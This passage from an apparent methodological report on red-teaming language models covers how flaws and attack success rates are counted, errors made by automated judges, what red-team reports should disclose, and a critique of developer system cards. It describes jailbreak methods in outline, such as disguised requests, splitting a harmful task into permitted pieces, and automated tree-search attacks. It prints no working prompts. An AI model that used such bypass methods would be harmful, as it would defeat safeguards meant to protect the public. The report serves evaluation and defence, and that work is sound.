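A company that wanted to look thorough could choose the last row, and one that wanted a larger testing budget could choose the first. Capture-recapture has the same problem. Two teams will almost never write the same prompt, so counting prompts makes the estimated total enormous. If they count broad weaknesses instead, nearly all their findings overlap, and the estimated total is little higher than the number already found.

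Fuzzers also need a rule for what counts as a duplicate. Böhme notes that the fuzzer AFL groups similar paths and counts each group as one. But AFL applies its rule the same way every time, while red-teamers usually have to judge whether two jailbreaks are the same. Small matching errors can make the estimate much less reliable. When Theodoro duplicated a twentieth of the entries in all three logs, the 95 percent range contained the true total only 9 percent of the time.

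*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts unique, validated vulnerabilities and scores each one's novelty by its distance from known attacks. This prevents a program from earning credit for thousands of copies of one prompt. But the score depends on how the researchers measure distance, and two prompts with very different wording may exploit the same weakness. FAR.AI's correction for near-duplicates is open to the same objection.

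For a developer, the most useful definition of one flaw is probably whatever a single repair removes. The tutor's company could change the filter to take account of earlier messages, rerun all 200 successful attacks, and count those that stop working as one flaw. This is harder when the repair involves retraining the model, because retraining can block the particular prompts without fixing the underlying weakness, or change the model's behaviour in unrelated ways. The company should therefore try new variations on the blocked attacks before it counts the flaw as repaired. Outside testers usually can't make these repairs, so they may have to count disguises instead. Both the company and outside testers should choose their definition before they see which one gives the more flattering estimate.

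## Whether reported success rates measure what they claim

An attack success rate also depends on how testers count successes. They choose a set of goals, usually harmful requests, and decide how many attempts to make at each one. They need a rule for combining the attempts at a goal into one success or failure, and a judge to mark each answer. Changing any of these can change the rate even if the target stays the same.

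### How the rule changes the rate

Suppose every attempt on the chemistry tutor has an independent 5 percent chance of success. If the testers try each request once, the success rate should be about 5 percent. If they try each request ten times and count it as a success when any attempt works, the expected rate is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. With 100 attempts per request, it is over 99 percent.

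Converting a one-attempt success rate into a ten-attempt rate by calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and the requests equally hard. If a model always answers 1 of 20 requests and never answers the other 19, the rate stays at 5 percent however often the testers try. Readers therefore can't make the conversion unless the report gives results for each request.

Repeating a request can get a real model to comply without any jailbreak. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers sent a model 50 unaltered requests and collected 100 answers to each. When they read the answers, they found at least one success for about 42 percent of the requests. An automatic judge that counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, even an incoherent one, gave a rate of 100 percent.

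Testers also have to decide whether to measure how often a single attack works across all the goals or to count a goal as met if any attack works on it. Suppose five disguises each get answers to a different eight of the tutor's 40 requests. The success rate is 100 percent if a request counts when any disguise works on it, but 20 percent for the best single disguise. Researchers have used the name "Top-1" for both measures.

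The right way to count successes depends on the threat model. Counting an attack as successful if any of 100 attempts works makes sense for an attacker who can try that often and recognise a good answer. The attacker assumed for the tutor has no training in chemistry, and might get one correct recipe among 99 wrong ones without being able to tell which it was.

### When two rates are comparable

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, published in January 2026, Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, set out when success rates can be compared. They note that a team that records rates of 65 percent for one jailbreak and 40 percent for another knows which did better in its own tests. The team usually wants to conclude that the first is better in general, just as doctors run a trial to learn about future patients.

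The recorded success rate estimates the probability that an attack succeeds under a particular threat model. To define that probability, testers have to specify which answers count as harmful, the range of the attacker's goals, and the conditions of the attack, such as the number of attempts.

Two attack success rates should be compared only if the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, for example, wouldn't show which drug is better. Each rate must also be a valid measurement of its own probability, so the test requests have to represent the attacker's goals and the judge has to apply the intended definition of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that rates are comparable if they meet both conditions, and that many published comparisons don't. A larger sample can't fix such a comparison, because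 it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

One study reported success rates of 89 percent for its own jailbreak and 31 percent for a rival on the same model, Llama 2. For its own method, the study collected 392 answers to each request and had a scoring program choose which one to judge, while the rival method got one answer per request. A request with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98 percent of the time. The study's method may be better, but these two rates can't show that. A fairer test would have given the rival 392 attempts as well.

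Chouldechova and colleagues measured how often repeating a request works without a jailbreak. They sent 160 unaltered requests to a version of Llama 2 fifty times each, on a setting that makes answers more varied, and got at least one success for 83 percent of them. An earlier study of 17 jailbreaks, which allowed about as many attempts, reported 88 percent for the best jailbreak on that model and less than 60 percent for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so their results aren't strictly comparable. But the earlier study compared its jailbreaks with a baseline of one attempt per request, which probably made them look much more effective than they were.

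A high success rate on the same 160 requests is also weak evidence that a model is unsafe, because some of the requests aren't clearly harmful. In the earlier study, they were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven and not in two.

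None of this applies to an exercise that aims only to show that a flaw exists. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that such exercises produce useful examples without measuring anything, so they don't need to report a success rate.

### Successes that the judge misses

A judge makes a false positive by marking a failed attack as a success, and a false negative by marking a successful attack as a failure. FAR.AI measured both for the automated judge behind its leaderboard by having its red-teamers label 600 answers by hand and compare their labels with the judge's verdicts. The judge scores how fully an answer complies, how relevant it is, and how much of the expected harmful content it contains, and an answer has to pass on all three.

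Timm and colleagues initially found 10 false positives and 74 false negatives. Reviewers then relabelled those 84 answers without seeing the earlier verdicts, and agreed with the judge on 18. That left 8 of 354 failed attacks wrongly flagged (2.3 percent) and 58 of 246 successful ones missed (23.6 percent). These rates may slightly understate the judge's errors, because only the disagreements were rechecked, so the second review could remove apparent errors but could not reveal new ones.

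With these error rates, a reader can work back from the reported rate r to the true rate t. The judge catches 76.4 percent of the successes and wrongly adds 2.3 percent of the failures, so r = 0.764t + 0.023(1 − t). Solving for t gives

t = (r − 0.023) / (1 − 0.023 − 0.236)

For a reported rate of 70 percent, the corrected rate is 0.677/0.741, or about 91 percent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which statisticians have known since 1978.

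An attack would have to work on about 98 percent of requests to score 75 percent on average, which is FAR.AI's bar for a universal jailbreak. An attack that actually worked on 91 percent of requests could therefore easily fall short.

The judge's errors also varied between domains. The last column of the table shows the average score an attack would get if it worked on every request.

| Domain | Failed attacks wrongly flagged | Successes missed | Score of an attack that always works |
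|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| Explosives | 1% | 27% | 73% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2% | 23% | 77% |
| Chemistry | 8% | 19% | 81% |
| Cyber | 0% | 11% | 89% |

In biology, even a perfect attack would usually miss the 75 percent bar. That may partly explain why FAR.AI's random search found no biology jailbreak for any model. But each of the judge's miss rates was estimated from only 42 to 60 successful attacks. Some attacks on Grok and Gemini also passed the bar for explosives, where the table suggests even a perfect attack would average only 73 percent. The judge probably misses fewer successes from some attacks than from others.

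The way FAR.AI chose the 600 answers adds more uncertainty. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it picked roughly equal numbers of answers that the judge had flagged and had not flagged, whatever their proportions in the full set. Of the 194 flagged answers, 188 were real successes, as were 58 of the 206 unflagged ones (28 percent). If those shares held for an attack with a reported rate of 70 percent, its true rate would be about 76 percent. The true rate is probably between 76 and 91 percent, because an attack that usually works is likely to have a higher than average share of real successes among its unflagged answers.

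### Too few successes on the strongest models

The success rates for the models that did best can't be corrected for successful attacks the judge missed. FAR.AI's team labelled 100 random answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and 100 from GPT-5.5. It first counted five successful attacks on GPT-5.5, all missed by the judge, but a second review rejected all five. With no confirmed successes on either model, the team couldn't estimate how many the judge misses. The sample didn't include Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the top two models on the leaderboard.

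Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's errors don't affect the ranking because the error rates are similar across models. For false negatives, that claim is based on only two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 25 percent and Grok 4.3 at 23 percent. The hand-labelled answers are better evidence that the judge didn't miss large numbers of successful attacks. By the rule of three, at most about 3 percent of such answers from Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 were successes. But a random sample of 100 answers could easily miss one successful attack in 1,500.

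Borrowing the error rates from Grok or Gemini could make the estimate worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) corrected two models' scores on biology exam questions with one shared set of error rates. The judge was much better at marking one model's answers than the other's, and the corrected scores ranked the worse model higher with high confidence.

A judge with the same overall accuracy on two systems can still create a false difference between them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks truly succeed half the time on both systems and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on both. If the judge makes more false positives on the first system and more false negatives on the second, the reported success rates could be 60 percent for the first and 46 percent for the second. They also cite a published test in which changing the judge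 reversed the ranking of two models. One judge gave success rates of 24 percent for Claude Haiku and 40 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while another gave 64 and 36 percent.

### False alarms that add up

False positives inflate the success rate much more when testers make many attempts at each request and count it as a success if any attempt succeeds. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2.3 percent of harmless answers, and its errors are independent. If an AI tutor gives 100 harmless answers to a request, the judge has about a 90 percent chance of flagging at least one. The testers could then report a success rate of about 90 percent against a tutor that never gave a harmful answer.

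Errors by automated judges seem to have inflated some reported success rates in jailbreak research. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such judges with 6,642 human labels of answers from small and medium-sized open models. On a balanced set, the judges did little better than chance. One attack, which made up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest reported success rate in one comparison but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives.

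*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports near-chance accuracy for automated judges, but people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out most of the easy cases, such as plain refusals, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. It is still worrying that people agreed the answer was harmful in only 1,437 cases, or 22 percent. (The paper's text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups.) Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes. Collecting several flagged answers per request, instead of stopping at the first, worked better.

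### Sampling error and repeated runs

Even with a perfect judge, a different set of requests would give a somewhat different rate. If an attack works on 34 of the tutor's 40 requests, its success rate is 85 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 71 to 93 percent. Making 800 attempts at the same 40 requests would give a much better estimate for those requests but add little information about others.

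Repeating a test on the same requests can also give a different result, because chatbots vary their answers. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that a single run misclassifies 7.6 percent of requests. Totals may be steadier than individual results, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a safety test for AI agents, reports that the overall success rate stayed fairly stable when 60 of its cases were run three times, and that the number of successes varied by at most one in 27 of 30 categories. The category result is weaker evidence than it seems, because categories averaged two cases each, and with two cases a change of one moves the success rate by 50 percentage points.

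A confidence interval should account for uncertainty about the judge as well as sampling error. For a reported rate of 70 percent on 72 requests, the number FAR.AI used in each domain, the ordinary interval is about 59 to 79 percent. Correcting the rate with FAR.AI's error rates and the formula from Lee and colleagues gives an estimate of 91 percent, which is outside that interval, and a new interval of about 75 to 100 percent.

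According to NIST, the US standards institute, some ways of computing test results produce invalid estimates of uncertainty or rest on assumptions that evaluators haven't noticed. Its statisticians recommend explicit statistical models, which can estimate how hard each test item is and how much each source of variation contributes to the result (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*).

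### A contest that required statistics

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, where 495 participants submitted 200 reports on OLMo, an open language model protected by a separate filter. Participants had to show that the system violated its model card, a document describing what it should and shouldn't do. One bad answer usually wasn't enough. According to CSET (2024), participants had to prove that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs.

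The card stated, for example, that the model would refuse at least 95 percent of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A single toxic answer is consistent with that promise. Two answers to 20 such questions are also consistent with it, because a model with a refusal rate of exactly 95 percent would answer at least two of the 20 about 26 percent of the time. Ten answers to 100 questions would be good evidence against the promise, since the same model would answer at least ten only about 3 percent of the time.

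Most early submissions failed the first review, often because they demonstrated a known type of failure without showing that it was systematic. On the first day, the organisers introduced $50 prizes for interesting single prompts and $500 prizes for systematic flaws. Participants then began mass-producing individual jailbreaks, so by the end of the day the organisers had stopped paying $50 for them.

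In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, Colin Shea-Blymyer describes winning the prize for best single submission after finding that the model would confidently summarise laws that didn't exist. He had eight prompts that worked with high probability, but the judges asked for 20 before they would consider him for the larger prize. He attributes his win to showing that the model was unsuitable for a whole class of uses. The organisers added a warning about professional advice to the model card.

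Statistical evidence can mislead if testers choose which results to report. Suppose someone tests 20 groups with 100 questions each, and the model has the same 95 percent chance of refusing each question. There is about a 43 percent chance that the model will answer ten or more questions for at least one group, which would look like a flaw specific to that group. The contest's software recorded every prompt and answer, so the judges could find out if participants reported only the failures. The judges' spot checks found several submissions whose data contradicted their arguments.

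The contest's standard suited claims about how often a model misbehaves, but it would be a poor one for the most dangerous harms. If the tutor gives one student a working recipe for a nerve agent, the company shouldn't wait for 19 more examples before acting.

### Tracking one system over time

Even a rough success rate is useful to a developer tracking its own system if the requests, attacks, number of attempts and judge stay the same, and the judge's error rates stay about the same. With FAR.AI's error rates, every change of 10 percentage points in the true rate changes the reported rate by about 7.4 points. The reported rate would understate the improvement from a new filter, but would still show that the filter had helped.

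The same judge may have different error rates on different targets. Chouldechova and colleagues cite researchers who found that their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of answering safely for harmful compliance. If the tutor's new version declined requests in a similar style, the reported attack success rate could rise even though the tutor had become safer. The company can check for this by having people label a fresh sample of answers from each version.

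The test also loses its value if the developer trains the model on the test requests. Keeping some requests out of training helps, but the success rate still doesn't measure how well the model resists attacks invented after the test was designed.

Very low success rates are hard to track with an imperfect judge. If the judge wrongly flags 2.3 percent of failed attacks as successes, the reported rate will stay near 2.3 percent even after the developer has fixed every flaw. When rates are that low, the developer would learn more by having someone read each flagged answer.

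## What a red-team report should disclose

A reader can correct a success rate for the judge's mistakes only if the report gives the judge's error rates. To estimate a detection probability, the reader needs to know how long the testers worked, what they tried and what access they had. Several groups have proposed lists of what testers and developers should disclose. The lists agree fairly well on how to describe a test, but most leave out the effort spent and the failed attacks, which matter most when the testers found nothing.

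### What the existing proposals ask for

The oldest of these lists is the question bank that Feffer and colleagues published with their 2024 survey. Before testing, a team using it records the target's version and safeguards, the threat model and what will count as success. During testing, the team records who the testers are, their expertise and incentives, their instructions and access, and whether their resources match those of a real attacker. Afterwards, it records the time, computing power, money and expert help the exercise used, who may read the results, and the reason for withholding anything.

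The question bank includes a direct question about effort, but none about attacks that failed. It is also a guide for running exercises, so a team could answer every question without publishing any of the answers. The question about resources was needed because the survey found that organisers usually disclosed costs, such as hourly pay, when the testers were crowdworkers, but not when they were experts.

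In a later study, presented at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2026, Ji and Shea-Blymyer interviewed 17 practitioners about what a report must contain. The practitioners agreed on the threat model, details of the method, the harms that testers elicited, and information that helps someone fix the problem. These headings suit a report of flaws, but if testers found nothing, two of the four would be almost empty, because there would be no harms to describe and little for the developer to fix. Hours spent and failed attacks would fit under the method, though neither has its own heading.

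The most exact proposal is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of what models know about chemical and biological weapons. It has 28 criteria, and a report scores one point, half a point or nothing on each. For full marks on one criterion, a developer must state which scores would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether it chose them before the test. Other criteria cover disagreements over what the results mean and how long the developer had to consider the results before release. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* then compared three model reports from spring 2025 with the criteria.

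STREAM covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that the first version isn't sufficient for red-teaming. Two of its rules would still suit red-team reports. The information must be in the report itself, because readers will miss what is scattered across other documents, and the criteria must be specific enough that a vague answer can't satisfy them. But STREAM's criteria apply only to the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for honestly reporting a bad test.

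*What information should AI evaluators share?* is guidance for all kinds of AI evaluations from ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI safety institute. It sets a minimum of five disclosures: the purpose, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. The minimum doesn't include the testers' effort or failed attacks, and most of the guidance on adversarial testing is about what to withhold.

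GovAI comes closest to asking how much effort it takes to break a safeguard. It wants developers to report, in a standard form, how easily people can bypass a safeguard against biological misuse and how the model performs after a bypass. It also asks for the rate at which safeguards block harmless requests. That rate matters because a filter is easier to make robust if it may also block many harmless requests, as the prototype in Anthropic's bounty exercise did. But if nobody got past the safeguard, readers can't judge how easy it is to bypass unless the developer also reports how hard people tried.

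Feffer and colleagues (2026) say a report should also disclose the testers' instructions, and call a success rate "uninterpretable" without them. That is a little strong, since a developer can still track its own system by repeating the same test, but the warning is fair for comparisons between companies. If a team can't publish the instructions, the researchers recommend describing them by the 13 properties identified in the study, such as length and whether they include examples.

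### A disclosure list

The table below combines these proposals and adds the items they leave out. The last column gives the working assumption to make if a report omits an item.

| Item | What it helps a reader judge | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Target: version, safeguards, settings, test dates | Whether the results describe the system now in use | They may describe an earlier or different system |
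| Scope: threat model, harms, languages and deployments, with known omissions | Which flaws the testers could have found | The testers covered only what the report names |
| Testers: number, skills, employer, who paid and who controlled publication | Their ability, and their freedom to report | A null result deserves less weight, but reported flaws are still credible |
| Effort: hours, calendar time, attempts and computing cost, for each group and target | The detection probability | The search may have been brief |
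| Access: what testers could see, change and automate | Which attackers they could stand in for | They had an ordinary account |
| Instructions and rewards | What they looked for and when they would stop | The success rate isn't comparable with anyone else's |
| Attacks tried, including failures, and how testers revised them | Whether the methods suited the target | The attacks were public and fixed |
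| Controls: results on an unguarded or weakened target, or on planted flaws | Whether the attacks could have worked at all | The attacks may have failed because the test was faulty |
| Success rule and judge, with error rates | What a "success" was | The success rate means little, though examples may still help |
| All results: totals, near misses, findings set aside, unpublished exercises | How close the testers came | There were probably partial successes |
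| Effort needed for each break, and to repeat it | The cost to break | The breaks prove only that flaws exist |
| Repairs and retests | Which known flaws remain | The flaws are still there |
| False alarms on harmless requests | Whether the company can keep the safeguards this strict | It may loosen them after the test |
| What the report withholds, why, and who has checked it | Whether secrecy hides a weak test | The reader can't tell caution from concealment |

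How much an omission matters depends on what the report claims. A report that demonstrates a flaw can omit the testers' hours, but one that compares two systems should disclose the access, instructions, attempts and judge for both. For a null result, the most important details to disclose are the scope, the effort, the attacks tried and the controls.

An omission from a report doesn't prove that the testers neglected something, since they may have run short of time to write it up or had security reasons to withhold it. A reader can allow for this by averaging over the possibilities. Suppose a report on the chemistry tutor doesn't give the hours spent testing, and the reader thinks it equally likely that the search had an 80 percent or a 10 percent chance of finding a universal jailbreak if one existed. The average chance of detection is 45 percent. If the reader put the probability that a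 jailbreak existed at 50 percent before the test, finding none lowers it to 35 percent. If the company had shown that its search had an 80 percent chance of detection, the probability would have fallen to 17 percent.

Omitting the hours spent on red-teaming greatly hurts a company that searched well and helps one that searched poorly. Once readers expect reports to state the hours, they should suspect a poor search whenever a company omits them without giving a reason. At present, so many reports omit them that this suspicion would often be unfair.

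### A system card read against the list

Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with the models on 9 June. A system card is a developer's public account of a model and its safety tests. This one has more than 300 pages, including four or five on attempts to break the cyber safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse. As in the production version of Constitutional Classifiers, a probe passes suspicious conversations to a classifier, which can block them. When it does, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces.

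The marks below apply only to the section on the robustness of the cyber safeguards. The card treats biology and prompt injection elsewhere.

| Item | Mark | What the section contains |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Partial | Some testers attacked Fable 5, others a version of Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards |
| Scope | Partial | The kinds of cyber task, but not how many tasks or which languages |
| Testers | Partial | Five named outside organisations and one unnamed, with no headcounts |
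| Effort | Partial | About 1,000 hours for a public bounty and 20 for one company, but none for the private bounty |
| Access | Partial | Clear for bounty participants, unclear for most others |
| Instructions and rewards | Partial | The general task and the existence of rewards, but no wording or amounts |
| Attacks tried | Partial | Several methods, including failures, but few details of how testers revised them |
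| Controls | Given | The same automated attacker run on less guarded models |
| Success rule and judge | Partial | A rule for the bounty, but no judge or error rates |
| All results | Partial | Breaks and near misses, but some percentages without totals |
| Effort for each break | Partial | Times for two organisations, none for the breaks in the public bounty |
| Repairs and retests | Absent | Plans for future updates, but no list of which breaks Anthropic fixed |
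| False alarms | Absent | No rate for harmless cyber work |
| What it withholds | Absent | No account of omissions, and no reason for leaving one partner unnamed |

A report has to state effort separately for each target, as the two bounties show. Participants in the public bounty attacked Opus 4.8, protected by the same classifier as Fable 5 and a similar probe. They made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes represent about 1,000 hours of work, or one attempt every 36 seconds. None found a universal jailbreak, and two found jailbreaks for a single task. The private bounty, on Fable 5, received 2,000 submissions and produced no jailbreaks.

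The "over 1,000 hours" in Anthropic's launch announcement therefore seems to have been spent mostly on a different model. If each submission counts as one trial, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.15 percent for the private bounty, fifty times the limit that 100,000 failed attempts would give. The card discloses the difference between the two targets, and also that bounty participants couldn't automate their attacks through the developer interface or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. These are serious handicaps because a real attacker with a developer account would have neither.

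The controls are the best part of the section. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would point to the safeguards and not to a lack of ability. An automated attacker, which could rewind the conversation and split a task into pieces, completed 73 percent of them on Opus 4.7, 57 percent on Opus 4.8 with its normal safeguards, and 5 percent on Fable 5. Because the attack often worked on the Opus models, its low success rate on Fable 5 is informative. But neither the text nor the caption gives the number of tasks. The 95 percent confidence interval for the Fable 5 result would be about 1 to 24 percent with 20 tasks and about 2 to 11 percent with 100.

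Because the card names the attacks, a reader can also make sense of results that seem to conflict. The unnamed partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none. UK AISI's testers needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got answers to single requests of this kind. In about two more days, they extended it to some multi-step tasks, but couldn't reliably complete long ones. A reader who saw only the partner's result would have greatly overestimated the safeguards.

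The card quotes UK AISI's findings, with a warning that the times don't measure how robust Fable 5 is compared with other models. The findings were interim, and the card's changelog, which runs to 25 June, lists no final results.

Another tester, Trajectory Labs, found a way to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser using Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards. It had developed the method on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. The card doesn't give the original development time, so a reader can tell only how long it took to repeat the break after an update. Trajectory Labs spent about five more days on UK AISI's automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, without finding a universal jailbreak. That result is useful to report because the same attack had beaten Anthropic's earlier classifiers.

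This report is fairly informative. It gives good reason to believe that Fable 5's safeguards stopped an automated attacker that had succeeded against earlier models, and that bounty participants with limited tools found them very hard to break. In its summary, Anthropic calls breaking them "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That may be right for most attackers, but UK AISI's progress in under a week is a reason to doubt that it holds for experts.

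### What changed in the next card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Claude Fable 5.1, appeared on 1 September and gives more detail on some items. It reports that Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. For another company, 10a Labs, it reports over 6,700 prompts but no hours, whereas the June card gave the company's hours but no prompt count.

The September card also shows why a report should include the findings the developer set aside. Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one was permitted work (finding and patching a vulnerability). In the other ten, the testers had split a task into requests that the policy allows. Six of these produced no working exploit. In the remaining four, the testers obtained a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps.

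Anthropic doesn't count any of the 11 cases as a universal jailbreak, and expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided. That is plausible, but Anthropic has an interest in the answer. A control would settle it: testers could give the weaker model the same four tasks without Fable 5's material. Because Anthropic described the 11 cases instead of reporting only "no universal jailbreak", readers can reach a different conclusion. Someone who thinks a real attacker would split up a task this way can count the four exploits as partial failures of the safeguards.

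A missing tester is harder to notice. UK AISI had made the most progress of any tester in June, but it doesn't appear in the September card's section on robustness. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic didn't give UK AISI the model before release. Someone who read only the September card could easily miss this change. A developer that drops an outside tester or a type of test should say so in its report.

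### An outside report on the same model

Outsiders can't describe a developer's safeguards in as much detail, but they can be just as open about their own methods. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), cited earlier as evidence for adaptive methods, reports automated attacks on Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 using 7,826 harmful requests.

The study should be marked "given" on the list's items for attempts, attacks tried and results. It reports 66,374 attempts on Fable 5, divided among four families of attack, and gives the settings for the adaptive attacks. It includes failures, such as the fixed disguises, which produced 17 confirmed harmful answers in 46,956 attempts. It also discloses that one adaptive attack on Fable 5 covered only 27 of 55 subcategories of harm, so readers know to treat that attack's total as a minimum.

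The account of the judges is unusually detailed. An automated scorer first flagged possible successes. Five models from five companies then reviewed each one, and it was confirmed only if at least four called it harmful. For the attack that searches a branching tree of prompts, the panel confirmed 59.9 percent of the flagged answers from Fable 5. Across all the answers reviewed, the strictest judge called 20.0 percent harmful and the most lenient 66.5 percent. These figures show that the rule is strict. But the panel reviewed only flagged answers, so it couldn't recover any successes that the scorer missed.

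Disclosure of the target gets a "partial" because Franco names the models but not the hosted service he used to reach them, and his description of the targets doesn't cover what happened when Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent testers of Fable 5 had prompts refused or sent to Opus 4.8. In such tests, some answers credited to Fable 5 may have come from another model.

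Most of Fable 5's blocked requests probably went unanswered, judging by the study's other figures. In the tree search, 91.0 percent of attempts on Opus 4.8 drew a response, compared with 56.1 percent on Fable 5. Attacks on Fable 5 also had success rates near zero on exploit development and ransomware, where attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded more often. If Opus 4.8 had been answering Fable 5's blocked requests, the two models' success rates on those topics should have been closer. One sentence stating whether the service passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8 would have settled the question.

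The study confirmed 620 harmful answers from Fable 5. This doesn't necessarily contradict the June card, because Franco counted answers to individual requests across ten kinds of harm, while Anthropic's testers mainly looked for a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks. The study's near-zero rates on exploit development and ransomware give the card some independent support.

Disclosing changes to the attacker also keeps readers from misinterpreting the newer model's results. Attacks that relied only on persuasive reframing succeeded 0.42 percent of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63 percent on Fable 5.1, an 18-fold increase. But Franco switched to a newer model to write the attacks between the two rounds, so some of the increase may come from a better attacker. Without that detail, a reader would attribute the whole increase to the target model.

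### What can be public

A full report of a successful exercise would show attackers how to repeat the attacks. ISED therefore distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and oversight organisations, and the developer. Most of the disclosure list can be public, because hours, headcounts, access, judging rules and error rates don't help anyone write a jailbreak.

Trusted bodies may also need the harmful requests, the near misses, the filter's settings and the testers' logs to check the public figures. The developer needs the working prompts and complete transcripts to repair the flaw. It may be possible to publish more after the repair, but the technique remains dangerous if the repair blocks only the original prompts. ISED gives another reason for secrecy, which is to keep test requests out of later models' training data.

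Deciding how much to disclose about failed attacks is harder. An exact list would save attackers time, and details of a near miss could show them where to continue. Readers need only the broad types of attack, the hours spent on each and how far each one got. For example, the team could report that it spent sixty hours on attacks spread over several messages, which produced harmless fragments. This would give the defender's customers a good idea of the search while giving an attacker very little help.

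FAR.AI's leaderboard shows how this can work. The public report describes the types of attack and how often they succeeded, and includes two shortened transcripts. Timm and colleagues sent the unredacted transcripts privately to the affected companies. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI also withheld some attacks. The rankings still carry some risk because they show attackers which models are easiest to break, and FAR.AI warns that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others. But customers also need to know which models are weak, and anyone can find a weak model without the rankings by trying several.

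Private disclosure requires someone at the company to receive it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks, although companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it. A safe and reliable channel would benefit FAR.AI, which Gleave runs, but it would also benefit the companies.

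Secrecy can also hide a weak exercise. McCaslin and colleagues propose that a developer share details too sensitive to publish with an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement about them in the report. The same approach would suit red-teaming. The statement has to be specific to be useful. "We reviewed the exercise" adds little, while "we read the logs for ten days of our choosing, and the counts match" lets readers rely on figures whose details stay private. STREAM's model answers show how to redact without removing everything useful. One blacks out the dangerous steps of a laboratory protocol but leaves in the number of steps and their approximate length, so readers can still see how detailed the answer was.

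A public summary of the five-week exercise on the chemistry tutor could look like this, with invented figures:

> Six testers, two of them chemists and none employed by the company, spent 900 hours over five weeks in March on version 2.1 of the tutor. The company paid them by the hour and could not block publication. They asked for help with poisons, in English, through the chat window, and could see the filter's scores. They spent 500 hours on attacks spread over several messages, 300 on disguised requests and 100 on public jailbreaks. An unguarded copy answered 31 of the 40 test requests. The testers took 11 hours to find a hole planted in a copy of the filter. Against the real filter, they obtained 14 harmless fragments and no useful answer. A chemist read every reply. The filter also blocked 2 percent of ordinary homework questions. The company has since retrained the filter, and nobody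 has repeated the tests. We withhold the prompts because some may work on other models. A government institute holds them with the logs and has confirmed the counts.

Nothing in the summary would help a poisoner, but a careful reader can tell that the search was serious, that it provides no evidence about Hindi or uploaded photographs, and that the company needs to test the retrained filter before relying on the result.

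## How a reporting standard could be set and enforced

The chemistry tutor's company has little reason to publish a summary that full unless its rivals must do the same. A regulator or a large customer could require disclosure and a minimum level of effort, list attacks that the tutor has to withstand, or accept reports only from accredited testers. But a company could satisfy any one of these rules with a red team that learns very little.

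### Four kinds of rule

| Rule | What it secures | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose | Readers can tell a weak exercise from a strong one | Vague answers, padded hours, silence about exercises that went badly |
| Minimum effort | Nobody can present an afternoon's work as a serious search | Cheap hours that find nothing, and stopping once the total is reached |
| Fixed set of attacks | The system resists known attacks, and every company faces the same test | Training the safeguards on the listed attacks |
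| Accredited testers | The testers have shown some skill and can lose their status for bad work | Hiring an accredited firm that sends its juniors, or the most lenient firm on the list |

A company can meet a duty to disclose by honestly reporting that its red-team exercise was one afternoon of trying old prompts. The duty therefore does some good only if customers or regulators then treat the report as weak evidence.

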